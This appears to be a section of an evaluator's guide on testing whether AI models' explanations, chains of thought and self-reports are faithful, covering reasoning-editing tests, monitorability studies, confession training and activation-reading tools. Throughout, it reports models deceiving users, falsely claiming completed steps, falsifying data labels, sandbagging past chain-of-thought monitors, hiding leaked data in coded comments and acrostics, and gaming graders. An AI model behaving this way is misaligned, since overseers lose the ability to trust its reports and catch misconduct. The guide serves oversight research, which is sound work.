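An evaluator should ask which of these tests the vendor trained on and which kinds of edit it used. Mayne and colleagues suggest NSG itself as a training target. A model trained that way might learn to state its cut-offs plainly, or it might learn phrases that steer five particular predictors to the right guess. The evaluator can tell these apart by using predictors and kinds of edit that the vendor has not seen. The score will hold up only if the vendor has taught the model something general about explaining itself, rather than how to pass the original test.

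## Testing the written reasoning and the model's account of its actions

Changing an applicant's postcode shows an evaluator whether the postcode affects the loan model's decision, but not whether the model uses the income and debt calculations it writes out first. To test that, the evaluator keeps the application the same and edits the chain of thought. The evaluator needs the raw chain of thought and a way to make the model continue from an edited version. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public, but for a commercial model the vendor has to arrange it.

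### Editing the reasoning

The standard tests come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a model with 175 billion weights eight sets of multiple-choice questions and altered its reasoning in four ways:

1. They cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer at once. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four made no difference.
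2. They replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model carry on from there. If the answer changes, the model was probably using its reasoning.
3. They had another model, which could not see the question, paraphrase the opening of the reasoning. A fall in accuracy would suggest that the exact wording carried information a human reader would miss.
4. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. If the dots helped as much as the words, the benefit would come from extra computation and not from the stated steps.

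In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model had to work out what share of the population owns at least four, and it correctly answered 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed the 24 in its reasoning to 20, it arrived at 6 per cent and chose the nearest option below that, 4.67.

How much the reasoning mattered depended on the task. It changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems. An evaluator who wants to know whether a loan model uses its reasoning therefore has to test the model on loan applications. Paraphrasing the reasoning barely affected accuracy, and filler dots did not improve it, although Anthropic has since found that filler helps Claude Opus 4.6 a little.

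*LIFT* (2025) expresses the truncation test as a score. For step *i* of the reasoning, it is

log P(answer | question, all steps) − log P(answer | question, steps before *i*).

If the loan model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.9 after its full reasoning and 0.3 when the evaluator cuts everything from step 3 onwards, the score for step 3 is log(0.9 ÷ 0.3), or about 1.1. A score of zero means that removing those steps did not change the probability. An evaluator who cannot see probabilities can compare refusal rates instead. An inserted error can disturb the answer just because the sentence is out of place, and truncation avoids this problem.

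Results from inserting errors into the written reasoning are ambiguous in another way. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the altered step, or it may have corrected the mistake.

### Whether larger models use their reasoning less

Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning changed the answers of their 175-billion-parameter model less often than those of a 13-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight tasks. If that trend held everywhere, the most capable models' chains of thought would be the least informative.

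In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) found the opposite on a different kind of task. Xin gave 25 open models a puzzle in which four letters sit in four boxes and the model writes down the full arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one arrangement with a wrong but possible one. Because every later step has a single correct value, Xin could tell whether the model continued from the false arrangement, went back to the true one or made some other mistake.

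The smallest Qwen3 models (0.6 billion weights) followed the false arrangement through to the answer 16 to 18 per cent of the time, while the largest (14 billion) did so 97 to 100 per cent of the time. No model returned to the true arrangement in more than 6 per cent of cases.

Part of this rise reflects ability, because a model that cannot track the boxes cannot follow a false arrangement either. But reliance still rose with size when Xin counted only puzzles that the model had tracked correctly up to the edit.

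The two results are compatible. With four or more swaps, no model beat chance without writing the steps down. With only two, the share of puzzles that Qwen3 models solved without writing rose with model size, from 9 to 58 per cent. Larger models can skip the written reasoning on easy tasks, as they probably did on many of Lanham and colleagues' questions, but they need it for harder ones. The largest model Xin tested had 14 billion weights, so the study does not show which tasks a leading commercial model can do without writing.

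### Faithful reasoning and revealing reasoning

A model can depend on every step it writes and still leave out something that influenced it, so these tests can show that its reasoning is unfaithful but not that it is faithful. Someone monitoring a model for misconduct needs monitorability, which means that a reader of the chain of thought can detect the behaviour they are looking for, and may not need full faithfulness. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence for either property does not establish the other.

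Written reasoning can expose a model's false statement even when it doesn't fully explain how the model reached its answer. Halstead and Westover asked OpenAI's o3-mini to factor 6,340,427, which is 1,861 × 3,407. They could see only a summary of its reasoning. According to the summary, the model reached an answer by rough checks, realised that it had skipped required steps, and decided to tell the user that it had done them. The summary is a poor guide to how the model arrived at its answer, but that passage is enough to expose the false statement. Halstead and Westover admit that they picked an unusually blatant example, though the same prompt often led the model to claim that it had skipped nothing.

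Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-14B look for security flaws in code. They altered the model's internal activations and found some evidence that the reasoning step where it identified a flaw influenced its verdict. They then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the verdict and a reference answer, but gave the right grade only 42 per cent of the time. Grading every analysis "correct" would have been right 53 per cent of the time.

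In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters hidden in text would make a program reserve too little memory. This was wrong because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. The model had set out its argument in full, and the jury unanimously accepted it. Li and colleagues do not claim to have proved that this reasoning was faithful, but more faithful reasoning would not have helped the jury, because it could not follow the code.

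A monitor can also succeed without the reasoning. In another experiment, a monitor correctly judged in all 22 cases whether a supposed expert's opinion had swayed the model, but so did a simple rule based only on the final answer. Evaluators should therefore always run the same monitor without the chain of thought for comparison.

Li and colleagues want researchers to attach a short statement to each claim, marking every link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. In their example, a university audits a tutoring assistant. The evidence there would justify using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but not showing students the reasoning as an account of how the assistant reached its answer. It remains an assumption that the answer depends on the reasoning at all until someone runs a test like Lanham and colleagues'.

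### When the task cannot be done without reasoning

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect that monitoring will work for the most serious misconduct. As in Anthropic's argument about sabotage plans, reasoning too complex for the model to do internally has to pass through the text, where a monitor can read it. But Emmons and colleagues tested this only on Google's Gemini models.

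*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families. The researchers gave each model 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer and planted a hint towards a wrong option. A simple hint stated the option outright in data surrounding the question. A complex hint gave a rule, such as modular arithmetic, that the model had to work through to find the option. The researchers measured how often a model followed the hint without acknowledging it, and subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint.

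With simple hints, the rate at which models followed a hint without acknowledging it ranged from 3 percentage points above the baseline, for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B, to 38 points above it, for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the rate fell close to the baseline for most models. It remained about 5 points above the baseline for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-32B, and 17 points above it for Qwen3.5-122B, though Qwen3.5-122B received a different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but it almost always acknowledged them.

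Dhoot and colleagues could not tell whether models failed to decode the complex hints or were less willing to follow them after reasoning openly. They also used one artificial task and checked whether a model mentioned the hint, not whether a monitor would catch it.

Whether a task needs written reasoning also depends on the model. Most of the eleven models needed it to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 barely did, so a vendor cannot rely on a result from another company's model. Encouragingly, models usually mentioned complex hints even when they could have decoded them without written reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues warn that this appears to be a habit and could disappear if developers train models against a monitor.

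Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found a gap in the argument. They had Qwen3-8B diagnose thyroid conditions from patients' records, and studied cases in which it had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning. In those cases it could not have settled on the diagnosis first and justified it afterwards. They then deleted one detail, such as the patient's sex, and measured how much less often the model got the diagnosis right. The minimum share of correct answers that the detail influenced is

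(accuracy with the detail − accuracy without it) ÷ accuracy with the detail.

If accuracy falls from 50 to 40 per cent, the detail influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. On average, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of correct answers, and a note recorded as "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 per cent. The written reasoning almost never used either as a reason. Sex may be a legitimate clue in a diagnosis, but a doctor who read the reasoning would not learn that it had influenced the answer.

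The researchers also had the model reason from a record without the detail, then added the detail just before it answered. When the detail was sex, this produced about 7 per cent of the full effect, so most of the influence came from small changes in the reasoning. Bürger and colleagues suspect that a model has to reveal a factor only when handling it takes many consecutive steps, as decoding a complex hint does. Taking account of a postcode probably doesn't take that many. The loan model may need to write out its repayment sums, while the postcode may influence its judgement at several points without being mentioned.

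Their largest model had 31 billion weights, and none of the tasks involved misconduct. Their score also shares a weakness with hint tests, because a model that cited every detail as a reason would get full marks.

An evaluator therefore has to ask whether the behaviour of concern itself needs written reasoning, even if the task around it does. OpenAI tested this on GPT-6 Astra by having it secretly solve mathematics problems while writing software and hide the answers in its code. Astra normally took 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve these problems. A monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time.

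But Astra can do much more without writing out its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, could. The UK AI Security Institute estimated the length of mathematics problem it can solve this way at 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 for Sol. Deliberately failing a test takes even less reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11 per cent of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100 per cent for Sol.

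### Comparing what a model says it did with the logs

Claims about actions are the easiest to verify, because the software that runs a model's tools can record every command and its result. The evaluator lists each action the model claims to have taken, looks for it in the log, and marks the claim as confirmed, contradicted or impossible to check. The log has to come from the software, not from the model's own report. It also has to cover every tool the model could use, because otherwise a missing entry doesn't show that the model didn't take the action.

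In 2025, the research group Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. An evaluator could refute that claim by looking at the model's list of tools. A claim such as "I ran the tests and they passed" takes more work to check, because the evaluator has to read the log to see whether the tests failed or whether the model first rewrote them so that they could not fail.

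Evaluators should also question the model after it has finished a task. In a simulated research task, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. When questioned afterward, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Apollo did not treat Astra's low rate as substantial evidence of good behavior, partly because Astra often noted in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

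Evaluators can use logs to prove a statement false, but logs rarely show whether the model meant to deceive. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* notes that models occasionally state an intention to lie in their chain of thought and then do so, but more often make false statements that suit them. A model's raw reasoning can sometimes show what it intended. In simulated cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra often asked the user's permission for certain actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. The log alone would not show whether Astra had mistaken these messages for approval, but in some cases its raw reasoning showed that it knew they were automated.

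### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get a model to report its own violations. After the model answers, a system message asks it to list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note any doubtful judgement calls. In training, another model scores this confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission.

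In OpenAI's example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model could not count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to fool the grader. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. As worded, this is a share of all cases, including those with no violation. If the model broke instructions in 22 per cent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess one violation in five. Evaluators should ask what share of violations the model confessed, and how often it falsely confessed after a compliant answer.

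Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, that models learn to confess because honesty is easier than lying. A model that has rigged a programming test can point to the line that rigs it, which a grader can check more easily than a whole program. In one experiment, OpenAI used the same weak grader for answers and confessions. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate.

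A response on the forum LessWrong, *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, argues that honesty is probably the easiest course for models today but probably won't remain so. A grader can easily check an admission, but has to examine the whole answer to check a report that nothing went wrong. A model that can predict which false denials will go undetected has no reason to confess. The objection matters most for advanced models, whose work graders will find hardest to check.

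Barak and colleagues also report mixed results. Training made the model more likely to admit most kinds of misconduct, but confessions seemed to get worse when it had deliberately failed a test. It often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a rule against deploying high scorers. Monitors reading confessions were often worse than those reading the chain of thought at detecting whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. Confessions may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. A loan model might truthfully confirm that it followed the bank's listed rules and never mention postcodes, because no rule covered them.

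Confessions have the advantage of still working when the model writes no chain of thought. In September 2026, OpenAI named confessions and activation monitoring as possible ways to oversee models whose reasoning reveals less.

### What vendors disclose about chains of thought

OpenAI traces the fall in Astra's monitorability mostly to shorter chains of thought, which are sometimes empty. In several tests, the difference between Astra and Sol largely disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. In other tests, Astra justified its answer with a reason that seemed independent of what had influenced it. When chains of thought were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about how to write them 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol.

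Such disclosures are voluntary and hard to compare. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) propose five disclosures that every leading developer should make. They also assess what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose now.

| Subject | What developers should disclose | Current practice at the three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
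| Readability | An average score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) | Partial; Google DeepMind uses this scale |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests, each aimed at a different kind of failure | Partial; none reports a comprehensive set |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitor | Partial, with no common benchmark |
| Added value | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone | Full, but with different tasks and measures |

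The request for design details is a response to press reports that Astra uses a "looped" architecture, which would let it do more reasoning internally. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. It says it is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but outsiders cannot check this claim without knowing the design.

Davies and Bearman let developers choose the test, partly to make the scores harder to game. This also makes companies harder to compare, and even an honestly reported score can mislead. Astra scored higher than Sol on a test of how well a monitor could detect misconduct from a model's actions alone. Both models had leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra hid them in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol used acrostics and image captions. Astra scored higher because it hid the leak less skillfully, which readers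 know only because OpenAI described the cases.

Disclosure also does not oblige a developer to act. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI released Astra despite its own findings.

### What an outsider loses with a summary

Li and colleagues warn that a summary of the chain of thought may leave out doubts, false starts and corrections, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A summary can also hide how readable the original was. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI added plain-language "translations" to the excerpts of agents' reasoning it published in a report on misconduct, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

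Evaluators who see only a summary also cannot run the tests described at the start of this section. The model did not use the summary to produce its answer, so cutting or editing the summary doesn't show what the answer depended on. Comparing models is harder too. Apollo could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 as the comparison for how often Astra mentioned being tested.

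A summary of the model's reasoning can still provide evidence of misconduct, as it did with o3-mini, though the evaluator should ask for the raw text in case the summariser introduced an error. A summary that shows no misconduct is much weaker evidence of good behaviour. If the vendor will not release the raw text, the evaluator can check the model's claims about its actions by running the model with tools that the evaluator controls and logs.

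## Comparing explanations with the model's internal activations

A model's written reasoning can omit a factor that changed its decision, and a log of its actions will not show that factor either. An evaluator with internal access can look for such a factor in the activations, such as an applicant's postcode that is missing from a loan model's written reasoning.

### What counts as a match

Finding the postcode in the activations is weak evidence that the model used it, because the postcode was in the input and the model may represent it without using it. To show that a stated reason matches the computation, the evaluator has to change the suspected cause inside the model and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

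Suppose the model says it refused an application because the applicant's income was low. The evaluator writes many pairs of applications that differ only in income, records the model's activations for each, and subtracts the average activations for the low-income applications from the average for the high-income ones. The result is a direction, a pattern of numbers that represents higher income. The evaluator then gives the model the refused application again, unchanged, while shifting the model's activations along that direction. If the explanation is right, the model should refuse less often. If it is also complete, a similar shift for postcode should make no difference. The evaluator should also try a random shift of the same size, because a large enough disturbance can change any answer.

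*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) takes its benchmark for such tests from Anthropic's circuit-tracing study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found a feature, a recurring pattern of activation, that represented Texas and became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The explanation that the model used the Texas feature to find the capital predicted this specific change, which random damage would be very unlikely to produce.

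Even this test has limits. The researchers found the features in a substitute network, built from parts that people can interpret and trained to imitate Claude. They measured the effects on Claude itself, which would expose a badly wrong substitute, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the features still belong to the substitute. Each prompt also took a great deal of human effort. And a failed alteration is hard to interpret. If altering the model's representation of income changes nothing, the stated reason may be false, or the model may represent income in another layer that the evaluator didn't alter.

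### How Claude Haiku 3.5 added 36 and 59

Anthropic's circuit-tracing study also contains a well-known example of a model's explanation not matching its computation. When Claude Haiku 3.5 correctly added 36 and 59, the researchers traced two parallel routes. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. Combining them gives 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

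The reply describes a correct method, so checking the arithmetic would reveal no error. But the two accounts predict different mistakes when part of the process is disrupted. If the model had carried a 1, removing that 1 would have produced 85. If it used the routes the researchers found, disrupting the one for final digits should produce a number of about the right size with the wrong last digit. The researchers suggested that the model had learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing them.

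This example covers one kind of sum on Claude Haiku 3.5, which is now several generations old, so it does not establish how often current models misdescribe their arithmetic. But it shows why an evaluator should not treat a correct answer with correct working as evidence that the explanation is faithful.

### NeuroFaith

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, turn the comparison into a score. A separate model first lists the concepts that an explanation gives as reasons. The researchers then look for each concept in the hidden states, the activations that one layer passes to the next. The score is the share of the listed concepts that pass this check:

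faithfulness = concepts that pass ÷ concepts that the explanation names

The check is weaker for questions that take two steps, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from. For these, the researchers only test whether they can decode the intermediate answer in the explanation (Ingmar Bergman) from the hidden states. When the final answer was right, explanations passed 68.8 per cent of the time for Gemma-2-27B and 48.4 per cent for the much smaller Gemma-2-2B.

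A true explanation can fail this test. Even when the four models tested answered correctly, the researchers could decode the correct intermediate answer only 48 to 65 per cent of the time. The models may have gone directly from *Persona* to Sweden, or the decoding may have missed Bergman. A pass is not conclusive either, because a model can represent Bergman without using that representation to reach the answer.

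Bhan and colleagues apply a causal test to the explanations models give when sorting news articles and legal documents. They find the direction for a concept, subtract it from the hidden states in increasing amounts, and measure how the probability of the model's chosen category changes. On documents that the models sorted correctly, Gemma-2-9B's explanations scored 96.0 per cent for news and 56.0 per cent for legal texts, while Mistral-7B's scored 86.6 per cent for news and 94.8 per cent for legal texts. A vendor that reports one such score should therefore say which task it comes from.

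The score also does not penalise omissions. If the loan model cites only income, and income did matter, its explanation scores 100 per cent even if the postcode mattered more. An evaluator can reduce this problem by adding suspected factors to the list and testing them in the same way. The sorting tests also covered only concepts that the researchers had chosen in advance and could detect in the activations.

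### Planting a concept and asking the model about it

Researchers can also alter a model's activations and ask what it notices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) of Anthropic calls this concept injection. In one example, Lindsey recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations for a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. At the start of its reply, the model reported one and linked it to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

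Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected the concepts Lindsey injected about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. The production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 control trials, though their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. A model's report that it has noticed an injected thought is therefore much better evidence than its failure to report one. Lindsey also warns that the models may invent the rest of what they report, such as that a thought felt "overly intense".

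Another experiment is evidence against Sarkar's argument that a model cannot draw on its earlier computation when it explains an output. Lindsey inserted the unrelated word "bread" into a model's reply and then asked about it. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account therefore depended on its earlier activations. The claim of intent was still false, because Lindsey had inserted the word, so an explanation can draw on a model's internal activations and be wrong about what happened.

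*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a newer Anthropic paper, examines which internal states a model can put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers looked for the activation pattern that makes the word more likely to appear, either immediately or later. When they suppressed these patterns, the model still wrote fluently and drew many automatic inferences, but it struggled with complex internal reasoning. This suggests that models do a good deal of processing that they cannot describe. That processing may include the two routes in the addition example, in which case better honesty training would not make the model report them.

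### How natural language autoencoders work

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a way to produce readable descriptions of activations without first choosing which concepts to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with copies of the model they want to study and train them as follows:

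1. The original model reads some text. The researchers record its activation, *h*, at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. A copy called the verbaliser receives *h* in place of a word and writes a description of it in up to about 500 tokens.
3. A second copy, called the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate of the activation, *ĥ*.
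4. The researchers adjust both copies to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

The loss that training reduces is the average squared distance between the two activations:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

To make this number easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error they would get by always guessing the average activation, *h̄*:

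share of variance explained = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the share is 0.7. The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss does not require the description to be true, or even to be in English. The researchers therefore first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and trained both copies on its summaries. This step alone was usually enough to explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser from drifting too far from the style of those summaries.

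The verbaliser and reconstructor might have developed a private code beneath the ordinary meaning of the words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code in these autoencoders, though the researchers think enough further training would probably produce one.

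### What the descriptions have revealed

The two-part design lets researchers test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the line break suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation.

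The new rhyme appeared about half the time, and some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". So the description captured something that influenced the rhyme, but the edit did not give the model a complete new plan. The plan may be spread over several tokens or depend more on another layer.

A more practical case came from Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 before release. A user asked the model to solve a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so the user would have assumed the tool had returned that number. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied on its own answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model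 had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive.

The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. As in the addition example, part of the computation dealt with how the number ended. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the sum, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool's result. The graph supports the finding that the model used its own answer, but it doesn't show whether the model meant to mislead anyone.

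In another experiment, a line of code in the system prompt offered a small reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, such as 42, without mentioning the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did mention it. Without the system prompt, the model always gave an odd number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random alteration.

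Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief that shaped the model's choice. In Šekrst and Geld's weaker reading, the edit may have worked like an extra line in the prompt about a penalty for even numbers, and the state it changed could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. The behaviour also depended on the size of the reward and the exact sampling settings, and the researchers found that it did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API. Removing the system prompt had already shown that the reward mattered, without the autoencoder.

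The best evidence for the method is a discovery it led to, which other evidence then confirmed. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the model replied, and in one transcript they did so before the word "vodka", the most likely cue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in its original language.

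### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contained false claims about the text, and that these did not become less common with training. For example, one description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that did not contain it. Claims about the general subject were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives the same advice.

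A reader can catch an invented quotation by checking the transcript, but has no similar record for checking a claim about a model's beliefs. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a line of code stating that it had used none, which the rest of the code shows to be false. According to the autoencoder's description, the line was a trick to mislead a grader, but readers can't check whether that was the model's aim. The same problem affects Anthropic's use of these descriptions to estimate how often models recognise that they are being tested.

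Šekrst and Geld argue that good reconstruction cannot fill this gap, because a description can score well by identifying an activation even if it is wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a verbaliser describing an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model as deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, the verbaliser could replace the claim about softening bad news with a false purpose and score about as well.

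*How robust are natural language autoencoders* changed the summaries that researchers use to start training these autoencoders. An autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B was fairly robust to irrelevant statements in the summaries. When the summaries were entirely implausible, it still reconstructed activations almost as accurately as a normal one, but 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. Anthropic's descriptions may therefore sound reasonable largely because of the summaries that Claude wrote to start the training.

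*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether an autoencoder's own reconstructor could distinguish true descriptions from false ones. The reconstructor ranked the right description above descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it ranked the right one higher only 60.2 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the difference from guessing could easily be luck. The test also counted the autoencoder's original description as true, although it may have contained fabricated claims, which would make the test harder to pass. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a reconstruction score to verify a single sentence.

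Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction slightly more than deleting false ones did. But the effect was noisy, and they tested only claims about the text, not about the model's reasoning.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) tried to reproduce the effect of a prompt change on two small open models, and suggests that even a close reconstruction of the activations may not be enough to reproduce the output. A figure of 0.7 for variance explained therefore does not mean that a description accounts for 70 per cent of what the model does.

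### Whether the descriptions add anything to the transcript

Even an accurate description is of little use if it only repeats the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025, revised 2026) examines this problem in two older methods. Patchscopes, which NeuroFaith uses for its two-step questions, inserts an activation into a model as it processes a new prompt and uses the model's output as the description. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations.

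Li and colleagues used questions from earlier tests of these methods, such as which currency a country uses. As a baseline, they gave the same model the original text without the activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly, the same as LIT and well above Patchscopes at 38 per cent. With Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 68 per cent, LIT 61 and Patchscopes 27. Success on such questions therefore does not show that a method has read anything from the activations beyond the input text.

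In another test, the model that wrote the descriptions had information that the target model lacked, and it often answered from that information. A tool of this kind might describe the loan model as representing "a deprived area" when that detail came from the tool's own information about the postcode.

Li and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, but Bazzani and Mossing (2026) did in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from the autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations than from the text. The descriptions revealed information that Qwen3-8B held but did not report well. But from the text alone, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B. An evaluator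 should therefore compare the descriptions with what the strongest available model can infer from the transcript, not only with what the model under test can say.

Descriptions are less helpful for finding causes. Karvonen and colleagues, who built the CHIVE system, gave an AI agent a transcript and asked whether a certain edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Some agents could also consult an autoencoder or one of two other tools that read activations. None of the tools made the predictions more accurate for either of the two target models, whether the agent was a Claude, GPT or Gemini model. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

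Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four of the published case studies, including the rigged tool and the Russian replies. In each, Claude Opus could guess the cause from an account of the behaviour alone, which weakens the claim that the autoencoder supplied an idea nobody would otherwise have had. The autoencoder's descriptions may still help an investigator decide which of several plausible guesses to check first. The experiment also barred the agents from altering activations, so it tested the autoencoder only as a way to read them and did not test the kind of editing that changed the rhyme.

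Bazzani and Mossing improved the method by giving the verbaliser activations from several layers and earlier tokens. They ended with a short round of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The descriptions became more accurate, but they were no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Longer training did not reliably help either, and scores on some tasks, such as identifying the period of a book, fell while the reconstructions kept improving. The autoencoder with the highest variance explained therefore may not be the best one for an audit.

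### What an outsider can run

For an open model, an outsider can download the weights and run all of these tests. Anthropic has released its training code, trained autoencoders for several open models, and an online demonstration. Training a new autoencoder takes more resources. For Gemma-3-27B, the main training took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. Reading activations is also slow, because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens about each one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

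For a closed commercial model, the evaluator depends on the vendor to a degree that varies with the test:

| Test | What the vendor has to provide |
|---|---|
| Asking a strong outside model to infer the cause from the transcript | Nothing beyond the transcript |
| Looking for a concept in the hidden states | Activations for inputs that the evaluator chooses |
| Altering a concept, as in the Dallas test or concept injection | A way to change activations while the model runs |
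| Reading activations with an autoencoder | A trained verbaliser, or the weights needed to train one |
| Editing a description and testing the effect | The reconstructor as well, and a way to change activations |

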